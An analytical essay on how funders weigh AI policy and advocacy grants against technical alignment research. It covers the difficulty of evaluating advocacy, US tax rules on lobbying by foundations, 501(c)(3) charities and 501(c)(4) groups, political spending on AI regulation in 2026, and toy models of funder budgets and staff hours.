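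A funder who records a policy grant as a win or a loss on the day of the vote may have to reverse that judgment years later. The value of a law also depends on what happens after it passes. Teles and Schmitt point out that the US Tax Reform Act of 1986, a famous bipartisan success, gradually unravelled, while airline deregulation and tradable permits for sulphur dioxide lasted. Failed campaigns can also bring about change. The Equal Rights Amendment never became part of the US Constitution, but the campaign for it led courts to make many of the changes its supporters wanted.

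### Brief openings and private successes

An issue can make no progress for decades and then move quickly. In *A shield not a sword*, an interview by the British consultancy Firetail in which Teles and Schmitt look back on their article, Teles compares advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers and one spin a day. Success depends mostly on when the right chamber comes round, but advocates must already have a bullet in it. Taken literally, his numbers imply one opening about every 55 years.

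A good policy group can look ineffective because it may get no opening to pass a law during its grant. If an opening has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the group has a 73% chance of seeing none in three years. It will then apply for renewal with a lot of preparation to report but no law. A funder who cuts it off may have nobody ready when an opening comes, and building a new team could take longer than the opening lasts. Funders also have to decide quickly, since a three-month investigation is too slow if a committee will vote in six weeks.

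Advocates have reasons to keep some of their successes private. A legislator may not want opponents to know that an advocacy group drafted part of a bill, and a group that boasts about its influence may lose that influence. Teles and Schmitt add that advocates often discuss their difficulties only with people they trust deeply, but that all of them have an incentive to exaggerate their importance. An outside evaluator can easily hear exaggerated claims without learning about the best work.

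Small donors have even less information. One commenter on *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, an EA Forum post about groups that can lobby without a fixed limit, found it hard to tell which groups were effective or short of money. Another recommended two, but added that some donations to politicians and political committees seemed five times as effective as the best 501(c)(4)s, and offered details by private message to anyone with at least $20,000 to give. The advice may have been good, but other readers had no way to check the figure.

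### Judging the advocates instead

Teles and Schmitt conclude that funders should mostly evaluate advocates rather than individual projects, judging whether an organisation notices political changes early, understands its opponents and adapts when a tactic stops working. For example, flooding Congress with phone calls once showed that the public cared, but it became almost useless when everyone did it.

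A grantmaker assessing the audit campaign would therefore spend less time on the two-year plan and more on the team's past behaviour. The grantmaker might ask what the team did when an earlier bill stalled, whether legislators' staff seek its advice, and whether it has ever dropped a favourite idea. Teles and Schmitt also recommend reading what grantees write, as the staff of many conservative foundations did, instead of demanding long reports and metrics. They warn against treating every staff departure as a bad sign, because a group that trains good advocates may regularly lose them to better-known organisations.

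The evaluator of an AI policy grant has been compared to an intelligence analyst, who combines official documents with insiders' accounts and knows which to distrust. Insiders may be too harsh about rival organisations or too generous about friends. Learning to correct for this can take years, so a funder can't simply reassign someone who is good at judging interpretability papers to evaluate grants in state politics.

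Their advice has weaknesses. Many AI policy groups are too new to have much of a record, and a record partly reflects luck. In the earlier example, a team that won three of its ten campaigns would have only a 78% chance of being one of the good teams. An evaluator who spends years among advocates may come to share their blind spots, and other people can't easily check a judgement based on private conversations. Teles and Schmitt say the conservative foundations' approach has repeatedly proved right, but they don't compare its results with those of foundations that used formal metrics.

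*Assessing Advocacy*, an article in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, makes a more hopeful case for formal methods. It quotes Teles and Schmitt's view that advocacy evaluation is a craft, but reaches a different conclusion based on its authors' experience. It offers a framework to support expert judgement, which rates a proposed campaign on nine conditions, including effective champions and good timing. Two evaluators who score a campaign separately can at least see where they disagree, and a funder that keeps the scores can later check which conditions predicted success. But the scores can't be used to tell whether a bill would have passed without the campaign.

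Teles told Firetail that organisations should measure things that help them improve, but he worries that these measures turn into audits once donors start looking at them. Nervous funders are especially tempted by counts of downloads or retweets, which give them something to report while the law they hope for is still years away.

### Who may legally pay for a campaign

A grantmaker who thinks the audit campaign is worth $1 million still has to find someone who can legally pay for it. American tax law sets very different rules for different types of funders and grantees. The numbers in the table refer to sections of the tax code.

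| Organisation | Lobbying for a bill | Supporting a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Heavily taxed, so effectively barred | Barred |
| Public charity, 501(c)(3) | Allowed up to a limit | Barred |
| Social welfare group, 501(c)(4) | No fixed limit | Allowed if it isn't the main activity |

Good Ventures is a private foundation. The IRS page *Lobbying activity of section 501(c)(3) private foundations* explains that the tax on a foundation's lobbying is so large that it generally amounts to a prohibition. Lobbying includes contacting legislators to support or oppose a bill and urging the public to contact them. The rule covers state legislatures, local councils and ballot measures as well as Congress.

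A foundation can still give money to a public charity that lobbies. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), the foundation owes no tax on a general support grant, even if the charity spends it on lobbying, as long as the foundation didn't earmark the money for that purpose. If the foundation funds a particular project, its grant must not exceed the project's non-lobbying budget. Suppose a charity runs the audit campaign and budgets $300,000 of each year's $500,000 for lobbying. The foundation can contribute at most $200,000 a year, and other funders must supply the rest.

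Even a spoken agreement counts as earmarking. This makes active grantmaking harder, because a foundation's grantmaker can't plan a lobbying campaign, agree with a charity to run it, and then call the payment general support.

The funder also has to keep checking how the charity spends its money. In one of the regulation's examples, a charity budgets half of a $100,000 project for lobbying but spends $90,000 on lobbying in the first year. If the foundation knows this and still pays its next $40,000 instalment, and the charity overspends on lobbying by the same amount again, the foundation owes tax on $30,000 of that instalment.

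The charity also has its own lobbying limit. Most charities can choose to use the test in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, which sets the yearly limit at 20% of the first $500,000 the charity spends on its exempt purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year can therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying. If it spends $300,000 on the audit campaign, it owes a 25% tax on the extra $50,000, or $12,500. It can also lose its tax exemption if it lobbies too much over a four-year period.

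Foundations have more freedom to fund research and education. They can pay for nonpartisan analysis that recommends audits, if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions. According to the IRS's *Taxable expenditures*, they can also pay for discussion of a broad problem that legislators are considering, as long as it doesn't address the merits of a specific proposal. Someone has to decide whether each report or advertisement qualifies, and mistakes are expensive. Lewis Rice's *Tax Court Addresses Penalties on Lobbying by Private Foundations* (2016) describes a foundation that paid for radio messages about ballot measures. The court ruled that most of the messages didn't qualify as nonpartisan or educational, and upheld severe taxes on both the foundation and its manager.

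A social welfare group is better suited to run the campaign because, according to the IRS, it can make lobbying its main activity. But the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* lists extra duties for a private foundation that gives to such a group. The foundation must look into the group's history and managers, obtain yearly reports, and report the grant to the IRS. The group must promise in writing not to use the money for lobbying, so the foundation could pay for the group's research on audits but not for the campaign itself. The foundation also has to get the paperwork right the first time. When one foundation left a grant off its annual return and corrected the omission after the deadline, the grant was still taxable.

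The rules on election spending are stricter. Charities may not take part in any candidate's campaign (IRS, *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*). The Federal Election Commission does let "super PACs", political committees that spend independently of candidates, accept contributions of any size from individuals. A donor who wants to help elect supporters of AI regulation can give to one, but a grantmaker at a foundation can't recommend that the foundation do the same.

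Coefficient Giving can get around some of these limits. Grantable's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, an entry in a directory for grant-seekers, describes a sister fund that can pay charities and social welfare groups to lobby. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers may be able to support the audit campaign through this fund and the other donors they advise, but first they have to split the budget, find a suitable source for each part and often get legal advice. Funding the interpretability project at a university would require almost none of this work. Some policy groups face a further obstacle because they work in areas that Good Ventures has chosen to leave to other donors.

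### The paused governance call

Coefficient Giving closed its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance on 25 January 2026 to free up staff for active grantmaking. It had meant to keep the call open indefinitely but had warned that it might pause it if staff couldn't evaluate the applications properly. It still expected to increase its AI governance grants in 2026 and said it would probably open more governance calls later.

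The call's six subject areas included drafting policy proposals, legal research and technical tools for governance, but not campaigning for legislation. Pausing the call therefore mostly saved staff from evaluating research and analysis, the part of policy work that outside experts can review most easily. The pause is good evidence that the team was short of time and expected more from projects it started itself, but only weak evidence that advocacy proposals take especially long to judge.

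The criteria partly match Teles and Schmitt's advice. At the first stage, staff looked mainly at an applicant's plan for reducing risk, track record and strategic judgement, including the ability to make good decisions under uncertainty and time pressure. But Coefficient Giving set a higher standard for general support than for project grants, because unrestricted funding is more complex to assess. The higher standard makes sense for a funder short of staff time, but general support gives advocates the most freedom to change course and is the simplest way for a foundation to support a charity that lobbies.

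Applications for a new grantmaking post in strategic communications closed on the same day as the call. Coefficient Giving didn't require grantmaking experience and expected many of its best candidates to come from communications, advocacy or campaigns. Later in 2026 it advertised posts in Washington for grantmakers in US AI policy, whose work could include finding founders, building relationships in the field and evaluating how cost-effective a certain kind of grant had been. Another advert, *Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor, AI Governance and Policy*, was for someone to support Coefficient Giving's own policy engagement and advocacy. The governance team also wanted Coefficient Giving to hire specialist recruiters to search for founders. The organisation was evidently trying to acquire political knowledge and contacts that it didn't have enough of.

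No funder appears to have published a comparison of the hours it spends per policy grant and per technical grant. Active grantmaking takes extra staff time because of the method, whichever field the grant is in. Coefficient Giving's technical and governance teams each gave roughly $140 million in 2025, so comparing the number of investigators on each team would be a start, but it could mislead if one team made a few large renewals and the other made many first grants. A log of hours that separated new grants from renewals, and research from advocacy, would be much more useful. Without one, the claim that policy grants take longer to evaluate rests on the reasons above and on the experience of people who make them.

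### Can technical research be harder to judge?

Technical research can look easier to evaluate than it is. Reviewers can confirm that an interpretability method works on today's models, but the grantmaker wants to know whether it will help prevent a catastrophe involving later models. A careful, widely cited paper may have no bearing on that. With policy grants, by contrast, anyone can look up whether a bill passed, what it requires, how each legislator voted, and whether a particular expert got a government job.

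Suppose the interpretability team has a 60% chance of getting a sound result, and a fifth of such results reduce risk. The audit campaign has a 20% chance of getting its law passed, and three fifths of such laws reduce risk. Each project then starts with a 12% chance of being followed by a reduction in risk. That chance rises to 20% if the research produces a sound result and to 60% if the law passes. But the law would have had a 10% chance of passing without the campaign, so the campaign is responsible for about half of the cases in which it passes. If the law passes, there is therefore a 30% chance that the grant itself reduced risk, compared with 20% for a research grant that produced a sound result, even assuming nobody else would have produced it.

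The numbers are invented, and they assume that evaluators know how often such laws help, though people disagree about that. But the example illustrates how a funder can sometimes learn more from a visible success in policy than from one in research. A funder that rewards publications because they are easy to count may get many papers that do little to improve safety.

Technical work can also do harm. A method that explains why a model fails may help its developer build a more powerful one. Evaluators who disagree about how much this matters may disagree about whether the project does more good than harm, as they might about the audit law. Repeating the experiment won't settle that argument, because both sides may accept the result.

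The audit campaign is still harder to evaluate than the interpretability project because its opponents adapt, its allies share the credit, and its budget needs legal review. But many policy and technical grants differ less in difficulty than these two. Engineers can test a proposed auditing tool even though its purpose is to support policy. Early theoretical work in a technical field may go years without a result that anyone can check, so its funder also has to rely mainly on judgement of the people doing it.

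## What an extra dollar does for technical alignment and for policy work

Policy grants probably take more of a funder's staff time per dollar than technical grants do. A funder that is short of staff may therefore turn down policy projects that would do more good per dollar than the technical research it funds.

To tell when that is the right choice, the funder needs a price for each resource. Let *p* be the good it could do with one more dollar, and *w* the good it could do with one more hour of evaluation. If a grant does *v* units of good per dollar and takes *h* hours per dollar to evaluate, the funder should make it when

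*v* > *p* + *hw*

If staff have time to spare, *w* is zero and this is the ordinary funding bar. If they don't, the grant also has to make up for the hours it takes from other grants. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving wrote that it expected to keep turning down many proposals, even good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets. Under this rule, that can make sense even for a funder with money left over.

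### One funder with $100 million and 2,400 hours

Suppose a funder has $100 million and 2,400 hours of evaluation time for the year. Technical grants do 1 unit of good per dollar and take 20 hours to evaluate per $1 million. Policy grants do 1.5 units per dollar and take 60 hours per $1 million. All these numbers are invented, including policy's advantage per dollar. Technical grants would then do 50,000 units of good per hour of evaluation and policy grants 25,000, even though policy grants do more good per dollar.

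If the funder spent everything on technical grants, it would produce 100 million units and have 400 hours left. Moving $1 million from technical work to policy takes 40 extra hours and adds 0.5 million units, so the funder can move $10 million before it runs out of hours. The best mix is therefore $90 million for technical work and $10 million for policy, which produces 105 million units.

Now a donor gives the funder another $1 million. The staff have no spare time to evaluate more grants of either kind, so the funder cuts policy grants by $0.5 million and uses the 30 hours this frees to make $1.5 million more in technical grants. The technical grants add 1.5 million units and the policy cut loses 0.75 million, for a net gain of 0.75 million. Another 100 hours of staff time would add 1.25 million units, because the funder could move $2.5 million from technical work into policy. One extra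 hour is therefore worth as much as a donation of about $16,700.

The table shows the best mix for different budgets, always with 2,400 hours. Money is in millions of dollars, and good is in millions of units.

| Budget | Technical | Policy | Total good | Added by $1 million more | Added by 100 more hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 30 | 45 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 75 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
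| 100 | 90 | 10 | 105 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 140 | 120 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 5 |

From $120 million upward, technical grants take up all the staff's hours, policy gets nothing, and more money adds nothing. But a donor who finds an equally good policy project without help from the funder's staff still gets 1.5 units per dollar. If the donor instead asks the staff of the $140 million funder to check a $1 million project, the project produces 1.5 million units, but the check takes 60 hours that would have produced 3 million units elsewhere.

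### Changing the assumptions

Returns in both fields probably diminish. If they are logarithmic, and the last dollar does 1 unit of good in technical work and 1.5 in policy when the funder spends $90 million and $10 million on them respectively, policy spending never falls to zero. The funder runs out of useful ways to spend money at about $109 million, with $5.7 million still going to policy. At that point the last policy dollar does 2.6 units of good, three times as much as the last technical dollar, because it takes three times as many grantmaker hours. Diminishing returns therefore make the independent donor's policy grant more valuable.

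The example also treats unspent money as wasted. If a saved dollar will eventually do more than 0.75 units of good, the best plan is instead to use all the funder's hours on policy, grant $40 million there and save the rest. A funder that expects transformative AI within a few years will put a low value on saved money, so it has more reason to use its hours on large technical grants.

Organisations may also be unable to grow fast enough to use the money. The next table again uses constant returns and a budget of $100 million, but limits how much each field can absorb.

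| Limit | Technical | Policy | Total good | Added by $1 million more | Added by 100 more hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 105 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Technical work can use 80 | 80 | 13.3 | 100 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Policy work can use 5 | 95 | 5 | 102.5 | 1 | 0 |

In the middle case the funder leaves $6.7 million unspent, and in the last case its staff have 200 hours to spare. A few missing organisations can therefore change whether the funder is short of evaluators or short of money.

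Finally, the example assumes that any grantmaker can evaluate any project. If technical and policy staff can't do each other's work, extra money for research doesn't take staff time away from policy. Coefficient Giving has separate technical and policy teams, so its policy grants probably lose less staff time to research than the example suggests. It is also adding policy staff. In 2026 it recruited Caleb Watney to build a US AI policy team, and Muehlhauser's team now has "International Policy" in its name, according to Coefficient Giving.

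### Is advocacy shorter of money than research?

*Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, claims that AI safety research charities have plenty of money while 501(c)(4) groups, which can lobby without a fixed limit, have far too little. In 2025 MATS received nearly $40 million from Coefficient Giving, and the research group FAR.AI raised more than $30 million from several funders. The AI industry spent over $100 million lobbying the federal government that year, while the biggest AI safety 501(c)(4), the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, spent $310,000.

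The writer blames the rules and habits of donors. Private foundations, most donor-advised funds and employer gift-matching programmes can barely fund such groups. Coefficient Giving can, but the writer thinks it worries about its reputation. The only notable grant of this kind in its database was $3 million in 2024 to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies Congress for AI safeguards. Individual donors face none of these obstacles.

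Some of the evidence is weak. The writer searched Coefficient Giving's 158 AI grants from 2025 for the word "policy" and found only three that seemed to be for policy work. A commenter quickly named five more recipients of over $1 million each, including the research group GovAI. Coefficient Giving's governance team gave over $140 million that year, about as much as its technical team, so it did not neglect policy research. The writer replied that these groups were all charities, which is fair but narrows the claim to lobbying and campaigning.

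The comparison between $310,000 and $100 million also sets one group against a whole industry, which lobbies about much besides safety rules, such as chip exports and government contracts. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, up 61% on a year earlier, and that some AI companies favour more oversight. Advocacy groups also do a lot that doesn't count as lobbying. ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent human extinction from AI, has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in four countries and works with popular media. It was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more, which suggests it wasn't desperate for money.

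Another commenter thought the real divide was between research and advocacy. PauseAI US and Palisade are charities, so foundations are allowed to fund them, but he thought they were short of money because most big funders dislike their kind of advocacy. If he is right, persuading funders would help more than changing the tax rules. He wasn't sure the shortage would last another year.

### Political money in 2026

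Large political gifts had already begun to arrive. Anthropic (2026) gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that supports AI safeguards. Anthropic said the group could use the $40 million only for public education and policy, not to influence elections, so the gifts funded the kind of work that was supposedly short of money. In July, the group also started a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

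Other donors paid for election campaigns. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) puts spending on the midterm elections by AI safety groups and individual donors at $48 million by mid-October. One of the groups, Guardrails Alliance, had raised $11.7 million, partly from people who work in technology. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts only super PACs and gives totals up to 6 November of $44.4 million from those that favour stronger rules and $27.9 million from those that favour lighter ones. Curi's and Gage's counts overlap, so they can't be added together.

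The head of an advocacy group was wrong, at least about super PACs, in telling the Project On Government Oversight about two weeks earlier that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". But the $44.4 million includes groups backed by teachers' unions and Democratic donors, who care more about who controls AI than about catastrophe. Some donors are also anonymous, so a small donor can't easily tell who else is paying or how much a group still needs. Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to super PACs by April, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*.

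The industry's side had more money than it spent. Leading the Future, a super PAC financed mainly by venture capitalists and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Brockman then withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI, and the group ended the campaign with more than $20 million unspent. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives a higher total, over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors, but that total includes Anthropic's money, so it doesn't measure opposition to regulation.

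Political groups can buy advertisements within days without first hiring dozens of people, but they can still run out of good uses for money. Leading the Future and the network around Public First Action spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose one New York candidate, Alex Bores. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Observers told him the groups had noticed how much voters disliked AI.

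The election results are weak evidence of what an extra dollar of political spending achieves. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general election races it entered. Public First's Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, but Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year, so many of these candidates would probably have won or lost anyway. No one has checked the estimate that some gifts to politicians and super PACs do five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s. *Stop donating to AI safety research* cites Meta's plan to spend $65 million on super PACs as a sign that such giving works, but Leading the Future's losses show that rich companies can misjudge elections.

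The claim that money was short was probably right about direct lobbying in 2025, but by late 2026 it was too broad. Groups that Anthropic and the other big donors agree with have had access to tens of millions of dollars, while groups that want to halt AI development probably still lack money. It is unclear whether donors will keep paying for lobbying when there is no election to win.

### What computing does to the comparison

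Technical work can also absorb more money than it could in 2024, mainly by spending it on computing. Coefficient Giving expected to commit $1 billion to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, but it doesn't appear to have published a comparable 2026 figure for policy. Policy would need about $400 million to keep the 2025 ratio between the two.

A funder needs very little time per dollar to evaluate a larger computing budget for a team it already knows. Suppose technical grants in the invented example took 5 hours per $1 million instead of 20. The funder would then give $65.5 million to technical work and $34.5 million to policy, more than triple the previous policy amount, because its staff would have more time for harder grants. An extra $1 million would add 0.95 million units, up from 0.75 million. Evaluating technical grants faster can therefore help policy work, provided that the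 same staff handle both or the funder uses the savings in staff costs to hire policy specialists.

But grants that are easy to evaluate are useful only if the extra computing they fund produces good research. If the last dollar of computing does 0.5 units of good because nobody has time to check the output, a technical grant that needs almost no evaluation can still be worse than a policy grant that is slow to evaluate.

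### Neglect doesn't settle the ranking

Advocates for policy work often point out how little money it gets. With logarithmic returns, the last dollar given to a field does *a*/*x* units of good, where *x* is the money the field receives and *a* reflects how much it can achieve. Suppose technical work gets $1 billion and policy work gets $100 million. If *a* is the same for both, the last dollar does ten times as much good in policy work. If *a* is a tenth as large for policy work, the last dollar does equal good in both, and if *a* is a twentieth as large, it does twice as much in technical work. A donor can't tell which case applies from the budgets alone. A policy campaign can also backfire, in which case it does harm even if few people fund it.

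The main argument for a large *a* in policy is that companies can ignore safety research unless the law makes them use it. This is persuasive for methods that are expensive or slow a company down, but a law can't require methods that nobody has invented. Suppose researchers have a 50% chance of finding a workable method, and governments have a 20% chance of making companies use it. If both must happen, the chance of success is 10%. Raising the first chance by 10 points adds 2 points to the chance of success, and raising the second by 10 points adds 5. With the two chances reversed, research would be the better investment, even if it already had far more money.

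The effect of an extra dollar on policy also depends on how much opponents spend. Suppose a bill's chance of passing equals its supporters' share of all the money spent on it, and the supporters spend $1 million. If opponents also spend $1 million, another $1 million from supporters raises the chance from 50% to 67%. If opponents spend $100 million, it raises the chance from 1% to 2%. The extra money does much less in the second case, even though a campaign outspent 100 to 1 looks badly neglected. Real campaigns don't follow such a simple formula, since public opinion and good timing can outweigh money.

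Spending by one side may also provoke the other to spend more. The Public First network started as a response to Leading the Future. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began giving to candidates after he saw Leading the Future raise money and back candidates early on. A donor to either side should expect opponents to offset some of a gift's effect.

### Small donors

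A small donor's main advantage is spare time and local knowledge. In the example, $1 million given to the $100 million funder adds 0.75 units per dollar, while a donor who finds a typical policy project on their own gets 1.5. The donor can therefore do as well as the funder with projects half as good. Someone who knows the founders of a new group, or has worked with them, may well meet that standard. A donor who picks from a list of names probably won't, and would do better to give to a fund that has approved good projects but lacks the money to pay for them.

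Todd suggested that small donors act as "angel donors" by funding new organisations with budgets under $250,000 and bringing the promising ones to the attention of the largest funder. Speed is useful because, as *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) reports, good projects often wait three to six months for a decision. Its writer, who works on AI safety communications and policy, also proposes that large funders pay rebates to a project's earlier backers. Rebates would reward good early choices, but they could also tempt donors to fund whatever they think Coefficient Giving will like.

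Small donors also have an advantage in American elections, because the law caps direct gifts to a campaign at $7,000 per donor. A thousand people can give a candidate $7 million, which no billionaire can do alone. The campaign must disclose the gifts, and only US citizens and permanent residents can make them.

A 501(c)(4) gift costs more than it seems to, because the donor can't deduct it from taxable income. Since 2026 American donors can't deduct the first 0.5% of their income that they give to charity either, and the federal tax saving on the rest is at most 35%. *Stop donating to AI safety research* works through the case of someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million in cash to a charity:

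- The first $25,000 brings no deduction.
- The other $975,000 saves $341,250 in tax.
- The gift therefore costs the donor $658,750.

For the same cost, the donor could give a 501(c)(4) only $658,750, so it would have to do just over 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. In the invented example, policy work does exactly 1.5 times as much, so the charity is slightly better. If someone with an income of $3 million gives only $15,000, the whole gift falls below the threshold and both options cost the same. State taxes and gifts of shares change these figures.

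### Large donors who delegate

Donors with tens of millions to give usually need someone else to find and check projects. Giving the money to a funder that is already short of staff may achieve little. In the example, adding $20 million to the $100 million budget raises the total by 15 million units and leaves policy with nothing. If the donor also pays for new grantmakers who supply 1,000 hours, the total rises by 27.5 million units and policy gets $25 million. Even at several hundred dollars an hour, those grantmakers would cost less than $1 million.

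Money can't always buy good evaluators quickly, so a donor should ask an adviser how many hours the team has left and what it would fund next. The donor should also say early whether the money can go to lobbying, because the adviser may otherwise assume it can't. Donors who ask Coefficient Giving about AI policy may worry about its financial interests. According to Manifund, since October 2026 Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures by default give the Against Malaria Foundation their equity in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, to keep their policy funding free of a financial stake.

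*We need unhobbled donors* warns that pooled funds reduce many donors' different views to one average view, and urges donors to make grants directly. This is good advice for donors with their own views and the time to test them. A donor with neither would mostly be giving up professional vetting. Such a donor could instead split the money among two or three advisers who disagree, and would still fund some projects that a single adviser would miss.

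### Grantmaking or direct work

The choice between grantmaking and direct work depends on which shortage a person would relieve. In the example with $100 million and no limit on how much organisations can use, a grantmaker who supplies 1,000 hours a year adds 12.5 million units. If policy organisations can use only $5 million, the same grantmaker adds nothing by evaluating proposals, because existing grantmaking staff have time to spare. Someone who founds an organisation able to use another $5 million would add 2.5 million units. A grantmaker could help in that case only by finding such a founder.

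These figures assume nobody else would have done the job. If the next-best candidate would have been 80% as good, the grantmaker's contribution falls from 12.5 million units to 2.5 million. The same discount applies to researchers and founders, though it can be small for people with a rare combination of skills. A strong alignment researcher who dislikes meetings should probably stay in research, even if the average grantmaker does more good than the average researcher.

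Grantmaking may be especially worthwhile for people with political experience, since policy grants take more hours and Watney's team is hiring grantmakers. It may also be easier to enter than advocacy. A commenter in Britain with five or six years of lobbying experience and good government contacts had looked for AI safety work for up to a year and seen only one or two suitable jobs. This is one person's experience, but it is consistent with a greater shortage of advocacy organisations than of advocates. Someone in that position could create jobs by founding a group or helping a funder start several.
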